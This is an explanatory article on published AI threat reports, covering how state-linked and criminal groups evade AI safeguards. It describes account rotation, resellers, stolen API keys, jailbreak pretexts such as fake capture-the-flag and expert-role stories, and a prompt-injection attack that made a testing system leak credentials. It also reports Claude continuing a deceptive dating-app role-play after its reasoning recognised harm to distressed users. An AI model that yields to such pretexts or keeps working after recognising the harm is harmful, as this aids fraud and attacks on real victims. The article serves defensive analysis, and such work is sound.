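# How state-linked and criminal groups get around AI safeguards: the evidence of published threat reports

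## What the threat reports are and which safeguards they describe

Since 2024 the companies that develop large AI models have published threat reports, which describe how spies, criminals and propagandists used those models and what the companies did about it. Most reports are sets of cases, each about one threat actor, a person or group that the publisher has identified as using a model for espionage, crime, covert influence, surveillance or weapons work. An Iranian actor, for example, used Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic, to build software for spying on people inside Iran. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently once the actor split the work into small pieces.

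A safeguard is any measure against AI misuse, from rules about who may open an account to account bans. Most of what outsiders know about how well these measures work comes from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google, which are assessing their own safeguards. Google has another source of evidence, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on those investigations as well as on activity in Google's own model, Gemini. Independent security firms also see the same groups' phishing emails and malware. Two of the three hacking cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) overlap with what the firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity had published. In one of those two cases, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly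 also sent phishing messages.

### How a case is made

An AI company's investigation starts with a lead, such as a tip from another organization or a request blocked by the company's own filters. The earliest published leads came from Microsoft, which follows more than 300 threat actors and told OpenAI about activity from infrastructure it already knew, so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped Anthropic off about a political operator in Kenya. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automated filters stopped a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The filter had blocked every exchange on the subject, but the investigators were worried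 by the military institute named in the application, so they kept looking and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

Investigators then review the accounts' requests, which are valuable evidence because users tell a model things they would hide from other people. Staff of Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs (services that route traffic through another country) and foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. However, the AI developer cannot see what happens to the work after it leaves the platform. OpenAI could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did with the code that ChatGPT had given him. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia. The main evidence of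 harm was what the scammers had typed in, which suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not confirm either figure.

State-linked actors are those working for a government or, as far as the publisher can tell, in line with its tasking. Publishers usually state how confident they are in an attribution, the judgement about who is behind the accounts. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence campaign. It has only low confidence that an operator recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security organ acting directly. OpenAI sometimes declines to attribute. In one case, it said only that a cluster of Korean-language accounts fitted what security firms know of North Korean hackers. Readers mostly cannot check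 these judgements because the companies keep the conversations to themselves. Anthropic gives each group it names a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number; the Iranian malware builder is GTG-30006.

The company bans the accounts and shares indicators, which are technical traces such as domain names, server addresses and account names that let others recognise the same actor. Sharing sometimes connects cases that looked separate. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI linked it to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

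Harm is the hardest part to establish. For influence operations, both companies use the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content confined to one community on one platform to much wider public exposure. For other cases, Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieved with AI than it could have without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of the operation. Nobody observes the same hackers working without the model, so uplift figures are informed guesses and should carry less weight than, for example, a count of refused requests.

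### From "productivity tool" to autonomous operations

The public record begins on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI released two posts on the same morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers' use of AI models* (2024). Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described five state-linked groups, one Russian, one North Korean, one Iranian and two Chinese. Their requests were modest. A Russian military intelligence unit researched satellite and radar technology and wanted help with basic scripts. The North Korean group drafted material probably meant for phishing emails. One of the Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

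The companies disabled all the accounts. They had seen no significant attacks that relied on the models and no particularly new techniques, and Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI providers when it found threat actors on their services, and it proposed nine categories of misuse, which OpenAI was still using, with additions, in October 2025.

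OpenAI followed its half of the disclosure with a series of reports. Google started its own series in January 2025 and Anthropic in March 2025. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. It concluded, much as it had in its first post, that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods, and it found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. It also said its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests.

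In November 2025, two of its competitors gave a different assessment. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, and were deploying AI-enabled malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously.

The reports of 2026 mostly continue in that direction, though unevenly. In February Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. OpenAI's report of the same month stressed that threat actors combined models with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several models at different points of one operation. By May Google was describing the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. OpenAI's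 June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered two groups of accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose posts drew little or no observable engagement. In August OpenAI reported on individual cases. They included a Cambodian scam network, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and a supposed think tank promoted by Russian accounts, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

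Two large reports followed in September. The 8 September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". According to CyberInsider, it describes a criminal who built and launched a large operation to steal login details in under six hours. He used a framework of several agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps with tools and little human direction. Townsend (2026) headlined his article on the report *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, in sharp contrast to the description of AI as "another productivity tool".

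Anthropic's report covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". In most of the report's hacking cases, AI carried out parts of the attack or orchestrated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. One group, which Anthropic suspects is part of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

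Two reports have appeared since. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November and subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes threat actors moving increasingly from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

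OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 differ less on how much is new than their tone suggests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers still used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but the model now does more of the labour, so an attack requires fewer people and less knowledge. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of damage, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported.

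Some of the apparent shift towards autonomy also comes from comparing companies that report different kinds of cases. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI's 2026 reports are largely about scams and propaganda, where the model seems to matter less. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in the Russian operation of October 2026, much of what a fake research centre published was original work by local employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Readers should also allow for commercial interest. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the short notice that accompanied its November report, both describes the threat and promotes a Google security product. The shift looks well supported for hacking,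 where several kinds of evidence agree. The evidence is much weaker for influence operations, and most of the content Anthropic found there drew little or no genuine audience.

### The safeguards, in the order a user meets them

The first safeguards a user meets are rules about location and identity. OpenAI does not allow access from China and blocks North Korea; Anthropic's list of unsupported countries includes China, Russia and Iran. These rules stop people who do not hide their location. Both groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and several of the Russian, Chinese and Iranian actors Anthropic describes used them to reach Claude. Identity checks can be stricter, but Anthropic says its systems may require them after detecting warning signs, such as the resale of access or an account operating from an unsupported country. Users who fail the check lose the account.

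Once a user has access to a model, the next safeguard is the model's training, which can lead it to refuse all or part of a request. When one of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" on social media, it gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but nothing on how to collect it. Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose. Many requests do not, because they are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Examples include translating a text, repairing a piece of code and building a website. OpenAI places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in this grey zone.

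A classifier is a separate program that reads a model's requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden category, so it can stop an exchange even when the model would have complied. Developers have to decide how broad to make the category. A broad category hinders vaccine researchers and people testing their own networks, while a narrow one misses harmful content just outside it. Anthropic holds that, at least for advanced biology, no classifier can tell a user's intent from technical content alone, and that the safe course is to offer the most powerful biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

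Account monitoring, the layer behind these safeguards, covers behaviour over time instead of single requests. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to link accounts to the networks that resell its models. OpenAI also says it looks for patterns of behaviour, because judging isolated exchanges would either miss threat actors or disrupt ordinary users. Monitoring is the only layer that can detect a purpose that no single request reveals. However, it requires stored records, and some business customers have arrangements for the provider to keep none.

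The last measure is a ban, which closes the account and often every other account that investigators can tie to the same actor. A ban cannot take back what the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national phone surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped his development work but not the platform, which was already running on local machines with a local model.

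Threat actors have found four main ways round all this, and they put pressure on different layers:

- Replacing accounts defeats bans, and usually the location and identity checks as well. It also wipes out the history on which monitoring depends. Some actors register new accounts in bulk. Others steal API keys, the secret strings that let software use a model and bill the use to the key's owner, or go to a reseller, a service that passes customers' requests to the model through accounts it controls.
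- Disguising a request works against refusals and classifiers. The user invents a respectable purpose or removes the revealing words. A wording or framing that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse is known as a jailbreak.
- Splitting a task is aimed at refusals and classifiers too, but it needs no false story, because each piece is harmless by itself. Monitoring may still catch it, unless the user also scatters the pieces over many sessions or accounts.
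- Switching models takes the user away from one developer's safeguards altogether. A second commercial model will have safeguards of its own, perhaps weaker ones. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately, is beyond the developer's monitoring and bans.

These layers may affect people differently depending on their skill. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so it let through most of the work of two researchers in state-supported programmes who were studying venoms and toxins. Anthropic also says that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since a more capable one would hide it. Refusals would then mainly affect low-sophistication actors, meaning people with little technical skill of their own.

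But skill is only one of the things that can get a user past a safeguard. Users can also buy access from a reseller, have staff register many accounts, or keep asking after a refusal. If the model now supplies much of the expertise, as Anthropic's hacking cases suggest, a person with little skill who gets through may be able to do a great deal of harm. The question is therefore whether safeguards mainly stop people with little skill or people who lack something else, such as money, staff or persistence.

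## Replacing banned accounts: bulk registration, resellers and stolen keys

Banned users can often open new accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI described a marketing company in the Philippines that had used ChatGPT to mass-produce comments praising President Marcos. OpenAI banned the first accounts and believes the company then tried several times to return. An influence operation with likely links to Iran returned less than a year after OpenAI first banned it in August 2024. Its operators seemed to be keeping their lines of work more separate than before, and the comments they generated now appeared only on X, whereas the earlier accounts had also written for Instagram and websites. A research platform that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 regained access within days.

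A ban is therefore an obstacle only if a new account costs the user something, or if the AI company can tell that it belongs to the same user as the old one. If an account costs p to obtain and the company takes L days to find and ban it, access costs p/L a day. With invented figures, a $20 account that lasts four days costs $5 a day. If the company gets better at recognising returning users and bans the account after two days, the cost doubles to $10 a day. It would also double if the account still lasted four days but its price rose to $40. The price includes the subscription, a phone number, a payment card and the value of the time spent registering.

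Bans are weak when accounts are cheap to replace. An account that costs ten cents and lasts four days works out at 2.5 cents a day. Banning accounts twice as fast raises this to five cents, which won't deter anyone. Threat actors have kept the price down by registering accounts automatically, going through resellers and stealing API keys.

### One actor with many accounts

The Russian-speaking malware author behind an operation that OpenAI calls ScopeCreep replaced ChatGPT accounts without waiting for a ban. The author signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened a new one. The author hid the malware in a fake copy of a tool that adds a crosshair to video games, and designed it to steal passwords and login sessions from anyone who installed it.

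Single-use accounts are an easy form of protection. Banning an account that its owner has already abandoned doesn't hurt the owner, and an investigator who looks at one account sees only a small piece of the project. OpenAI still detected the activity, banned all the accounts it had tied to it and worked with the company hosting the code to take the fake tool down. It credits its large-scale detection of cyber abuse but doesn't explain what connected the accounts. Their content may have connected them. The author pasted code and error messages into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see details of the malware and the servers that controlled it, and many of those details would have stayed the same from one account to the next.

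OpenAI thinks it caught the operation early. Some samples of the malware had reached VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but there was no sign of wide distribution. Removing the fake tool may have mattered more than the bans, since the author could replace an account much more easily than a way of reaching victims. The case is good evidence that an AI company can link single-use accounts, but OpenAI does not say how many accounts there were or how long they had been in use, so it does not show how quickly a company can do this.

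A fake-news operator in Bangladesh used fewer accounts for longer. According to Anthropic, one person in the rural district of Gaibandha rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The operator used a program to request Bengali-language stories favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. If the operator spread the work evenly, each account produced three to four batches, and losing one account would have reduced the operation's capacity by about a thirtieth.

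The fixed format made the work easy to automate and also gave Anthropic something to look for. After banning the accounts, Anthropic said it expected the operator to try again and had built detections around the operation's behaviour. It has not said whether these detections have caught anyone. Rotating accounts worked long enough for the operator to get the material. Matching videos appeared on several Bangladeshi channels, though Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels.

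One person could register twenty-nine accounts by hand. In May 2026 Google described groups linked to China that were trying to automate registration. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available script for registering premium accounts and immediately cancelling them. The script supposedly handles the whole process, including the puzzles and text-message codes meant to block automated sign-ups. Google does not say that the attempt succeeded. Another group, UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used freely available software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets several people share the cost.

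Automation makes accounts cheaper by removing most of the labour. Google also found actors exploiting free trials, so AI companies were in effect subsidising the operations. Pooling accounts from several companies means that a ban by one leaves the accounts at the others working. Both techniques now require little skill. The groups Google described took their tools from public code repositories, and some of the software has a simple interface that lets people manage many accounts without understanding how it works.

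### Resellers

Users can buy access from resellers instead of registering accounts themselves. Anthropic describes proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys. The AI company sees the reseller's account and server, which is usually in a country where access is allowed, but not the customer's name, location or payment details. If the company bans the account, the reseller sends the next request through a different one, and the customer may never notice.

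Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls these networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters". They spread their accounts over Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, so there is no single point at which to shut them down. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed requests from customers who were copying Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

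Resale also makes it harder to monitor behaviour over time. One account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. When so many people share an account, its history is little help in working out what any one of them is trying to do. Anthropic detected the reseller because its logins came through the same proxies as a set of accounts that the company had already banned.

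Criminal businesses use resellers too. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as real people on them, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. The studio obtained and rotated its access through resellers in China. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general detection of account abuse. It can then act on how an account was set up, without first working out what the customer is doing.

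Resellers can read everything that passes through them, including a spy's or extortionist's plans, and some sell it. The Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Another, MiniMax, set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Some sellers are frauds. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, offered cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

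The best data on these networks' customers covers Chinese AI companies, not spies or extortionists. These companies were engaged in distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others from doing it to Claude and has a commercial interest in stopping them. The campaigns are relevant here because Anthropic counted the accounts, and because the same resale networks serve many kinds of customer.

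Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba with high confidence. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

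The invented $20 account helps to show what a ban on a whole pool does. Imagine a reseller that needs 5,000 such accounts working at any time and loses each of them after four days. If the bans come one at a time, the reseller replaces 1,250 accounts a day for $25,000, and its customers notice nothing. Now suppose that the AI company links all 5,000 and bans them on the same day:

- If the accounts' ages were evenly spread, the average one had two days left. The reseller loses 10,000 days of access, worth $50,000 at $5 a day.
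- Refilling the pool at once costs $100,000, four times the usual daily bill.
- If the reseller can only register its usual 1,250 accounts a day, it needs four days to return to full strength, and its customers have poor service in the meantime.

The main difference is the interruption, because banning accounts one at a time rarely causes one. A reseller can guard against an interruption by keeping a second pool of accounts in reserve, which in this example ties up another $100,000. This works only if the AI company cannot link the second pool to the first. Alibaba's quick recovery suggests that its reserve pool worked, at least for a time. Anthropic has not published what the accounts cost or how long the second pool lasted.

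Heavy use also lowers an account's cost per exchange. At 850 exchanges a day, the hypothetical $5 comes to about 0.6 cents per exchange, excluding any usage charges. Doubling that cost would make little difference to a company of Alibaba's size, though it might matter to a lone fraudster.

Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi family of models, had been silently forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If the accounts carried no other traffic and the requests were evenly spread, each account handled fewer than six a day, and an ordinary person might easily send more. A limit on each account's activity would not have caught this network, but a comparison across accounts could.

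Forwarding also gave access to people who had not tried to get around any restrictions. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance-camera records of one person into what seemed to be Kimi and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests in a similar way, including some from a technician working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Both users reached a model that is off limits in their countries, probably without knowing it.

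### Stolen keys

Anyone who has a copy of an API key can use the model in its owner's name. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, use the model while someone else pays for the computing, and make the activity appear to come from the legitimate owner. The thief doesn't have to make a new fake account look trustworthy, because the key already belongs to a real company with a payment history, and the thief's requests are mixed in with plenty of innocent traffic.

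These keys are too long and random to guess. The ones Microsoft issues for its Azure cloud service consist of 52 random letters and digits, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). But people expose their keys, most often by publishing code that contains them, and thieves automatically search public code, websites and phone apps for them. Other thieves attack the software that businesses use to connect to AI services. In March 2026 a criminal group compromised a popular program of this type, and Google warned that many users' AI keys could have been exposed.

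According to Anthropic, one French-speaking operator among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. The affiliates also took any AI keys they found when they broke into companies. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. All the keys came from Anthropic's customers, and the group did not get into Anthropic's own systems.

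The stolen key was a by-product of a break-in and lasted three weeks, so in the earlier sum the price was close to zero and L was about 21 days. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Banning the account is also an awkward remedy, because it belongs to a victim. Somebody has to notice the theft, and then the AI company or the owner has to cancel the key. Cancelling may not be enough if the thief still has access to the victim's system. Some criminals set up fake AI services whose software stole the logins on a customer's computer and kept monitoring it, so when the victim reset an account, the thieves got the new login too.

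GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies, began attacking AI companies to get keys. It first succeeded against a company that ran automated tests of AI systems. The group planted instructions in the material being tested, and the testing system revealed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The group's software then switched automatically from the group's own keys to the stolen ones and continued attacking. Using similar techniques, the group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

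The group tried more than a dozen ways to access a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed but does not explain what stopped each one. Part of the reason may be that a stolen key gives access only to what its owner is allowed to use, and few customers have access to unreleased models. If so, stolen keys are an effective way to get round a ban but are unlikely to give access to a model restricted to a few organisations. The evidence for this comes from one group's attempts, as reported by the company it was attacking.

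Stolen keys can also support a business. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images with OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft offers through Azure. It traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them to users, often with different levels of service and payment, and the users produced the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. In its complaint, Microsoft puts the number of harmful images in the thousands and says the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, though it does not know exactly how they got all of them.

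The software mattered as much as the keys because, according to Microsoft, it was designed to let less sophisticated users use stolen keys without writing code. Three of the users in the complaint do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so the service may also have attracted people who just wanted access they had not paid for.

Microsoft responded by suing ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. When the documents became public in January 2025, members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but the accuser who gave that figure had motives of their own. In February 2025 Microsoft named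 four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases.

These are one side's allegations in a civil case, but being named in a federal lawsuit is a much more serious consequence than losing an account. Microsoft considers the reaction of Storm-2139's members a sign of deterrence. The reaction is evidence that the case frightened and divided them, but Microsoft gives no figures for the use of stolen keys before and after the seizure. The wider trade continued, and by September 2026 Anthropic was describing established markets for stolen AI keys and criminal groups whose only aim was to steal them.

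### How AI companies respond, and whether it works

Most of the responses rely on the difficulty of running a large network of accounts without reusing payment methods, infrastructure or patterns of activity. Google recommends that AI companies analyse network data connected with the services that pool accounts, and says such data helps with its own disruptions. In February Anthropic reported that identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing had linked the accounts used by DeepSeek. An operator can avoid these links by giving every account its own card, connection and pattern of activity, but that raises the price of an account and removes much of the benefit of automation. Reusing infrastructure at several AI companies is also risky, because the companies share indicators.

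Anthropic then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts, so that it can act against all of them together. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This information is still useful after a ban, because the organisation stays the same when its accounts change. Well-known companies, whose employees have public profiles and whose products have launch dates, are probably easier to identify than criminals who work under aliases. When someone uses a stolen key, investigators first find the organisation it was stolen from.

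Identity checks can make replacement accounts more expensive. By February 2026 Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often exploited. If it also demanded proof of identity from every account in a resale network of 5,000, the reseller would need 5,000 convincing identities. But criminals have ways round such checks at other kinds of company. GTG-50020 sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details to a real service, then took over the session once the victims had completed a genuine identity check. Anthropic does not report that anyone has done this to Claude accounts. Someone using a stolen key doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the legitimate owner has already passed any that were required.

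There is good evidence that linking accounts can work. OpenAI linked the single-use accounts of a careful malware author, and Anthropic found and closed a network of nearly 5,000 accounts. There is much less evidence that these responses keep people out. In February Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and it announced stronger verification and detection. By September it had found further campaigns by seven companies, including the original three. Moonshot's total was 3.4 million exchanges in the first report and more than 23 million for May to July 2026. DeepSeek's was 150,000 in the first report and over 12 million for just 14 days of July.

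These figures show that bans, public naming and tighter verification failed to keep out companies with money and a strong reason to return. Smaller actors might have given up, but the reports would not show it, because someone who fails to open a new account leaves little to investigate. The figures also do not measure growth, because the February report gives no dates for its totals and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic.

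The most useful evidence would be the price of a working account and how long it lasts, but none of the companies publishes either. The only hint about prices is discouraging, because criminals use offers of discounted Claude access as bait, which suggests that buyers find such discounts believable. A reseller that pays with stolen cards and also sells its customers' conversations could charge less than Anthropic does even if it lost accounts every day.

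## Disguising the purpose of a request

A user with a working account, whether registered, bought or stolen, still has to get the model to answer. Many threat actors do this by hiding why they are asking.

Developers train a model on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline, and it learns to tell them apart by what is in the conversation. Wording matters, so a model is more likely to refuse a request that mentions stealing passwords than one about testing a login page. The stated purpose also matters, because many requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful end, as does the context, which includes earlier messages, pasted files and the standing instructions given by a business that builds a service on the model.

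The Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic banned largely succeeded by controlling the context Claude was given. Its standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges to customers. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Missing context does not fully explain this, because in a few exchanges, including some where customers disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm and it continued anyway.

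The model cannot check what users say about themselves. The company may have a user's payment details and connection records, but the model normally receives only the conversation. Asking for proof would not help much, because a job title or a letter from an employer would be more text from the same person.

Most stated purposes are true, so a model trained to ignore them would lose useful information. Suppose that one in a hundred people who ask about a certain software flaw means harm. If half of the honest users and one in twenty of the malicious ones mention a security job, someone who mentions one has about a one in a thousand chance of meaning harm. Once malicious users learn to mention a job as often as honest users do, that chance returns to one in a hundred. Training has to set how much weight a model gives such a claim, even though the model doesn't do this calculation, and the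 claim becomes weaker evidence as more malicious users copy it.

Threat actors use a few kinds of disguise, all of them cheap:

- **A professional role.** The user claims to be a security tester, a researcher or a manufacturer, or tells the model to act as an expert. This takes a sentence.
- **A competition or exercise.** The user describes a real target as part of a contest or a piece of coursework. This also takes a sentence, though the user has to keep the story up in later requests.
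- **Neutral wording.** The work stays the same, but the revealing words go. The user has to work out which words caused the refusal.
- **Persistence.** The user asks again, with or without changes. This is not really a disguise, but it is often how people find one that works. It costs only time.

### From copied jailbreaks to plausible stories

The first attempts were crude. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described the jailbreak attempts against Gemini as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of low-effort experiments, some of them asking for basic instructions on making malware, and that one hacking group had copied published jailbreaks into Gemini. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that hackers from more than 20 countries were using the model but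 had not found any novel techniques. Google's *AI risk and resilience* later judged from the same findings that state-sponsored groups had been "largely unsuccessful" in getting past the safeguards.

Developers can read a published jailbreak and train the model to refuse it. Pasting one in also makes a request look more suspicious, because honest users have little reason to do so. A plausible cover story avoids both problems. When one succeeds, it looks like ordinary use, so investigators have less to notice. Google's January findings are therefore good evidence that copied jailbreaks mostly failed, but weaker evidence that nobody was getting through by other means.

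By November 2025 Google was describing false stories that got past Gemini's safeguards. A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been compromised, and Gemini replied that a detailed response would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practise breaking into systems. This time Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system.

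The hacker got around the refusal with one extra message and seems to have learned from this. Many later requests about attacking particular software and email services began with the same story. The hacker also used it for work on phishing and web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a hacked website.

Google pointed out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Gemini's mistake was to rely on a false statement of a kind that is often true. The change of story straight after a refusal might have been a warning sign, but honest users also explain themselves then, often because the model has misinterpreted their request.

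The Iranian state-sponsored group TEMP.Zagros ran into refusals from Google's Gemini while researching custom malware and tried several academic pretexts. Its members posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper or an international article on cybersecurity. Google does not say which of these pretexts changed Gemini's answers, so the case does not show how well they worked.

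The group also made the mistake of giving Gemini a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled the group's malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. OpenAI had similarly learned about the ScopeCreep malware from the code its author pasted in.

Anthropic documented an autonomous hacking campaign that relied on a false role. In May 2026 Google reported that giving Gemini an expert role had become common. UNC2814, one of several groups Google discussed in connection with Chinese and North Korean interest in software flaws, told the model to act as a senior security auditor or a specialist in a type of program code. The group added an invented account of its research and used these prompts to look for flaws in routers and a file transfer system. Tom's Hardware described a similar case from Google's reporting, in which hackers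 in China gave Gemini an expert role and a made-up scenario, then asked for plans to test the defences of potential targets.

Some hackers who tell a model to act as an expert may want better answers, as many honest users do, rather than to disguise their purpose. Google classes the practice as a simple form of jailbreaking, but it does not report how Gemini answered the same questions without the role. The capture-the-flag case is stronger evidence of disguise because Gemini refused the request at first, then helped after the user changed the story.

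A disguise can also be built into software. An Android spying program that the security firm ESET first identified contains a prewritten request to Gemini. The request gives the model a harmless role, which Google believes is meant to get past the safety filters, and presents the task as a geometry problem about the layout of a screen. The program uses the answer to tap or swipe in the right place on the victim's phone. The disguise had to be devised only once, and a person using the program would not need to know about it. Google disabled the assets linked to the program and found no apps containing it in its app store.

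### Refusals that held and refusals that gave way

The best example of neutral wording in Anthropic's 2026 cases is an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators presented the platform as a defensive tool against disinformation. They used Claude to build it and sold access to it as a service. It covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies, drew on census data and millions of voter records, and ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X.

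Claude refused or partly refused at several points. It identified one invented dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. That objection showed the operators what to change, and they negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Explaining a refusal helps honest users clear up misunderstandings, but it also helps dishonest users disguise their requests.

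Despite the refusals, the operators produced dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic does not report that refusals made them abandon any part of the platform. As far as Anthropic could tell, the operation did not spread to authentic communities, but nothing suggests that the refusals were the reason.

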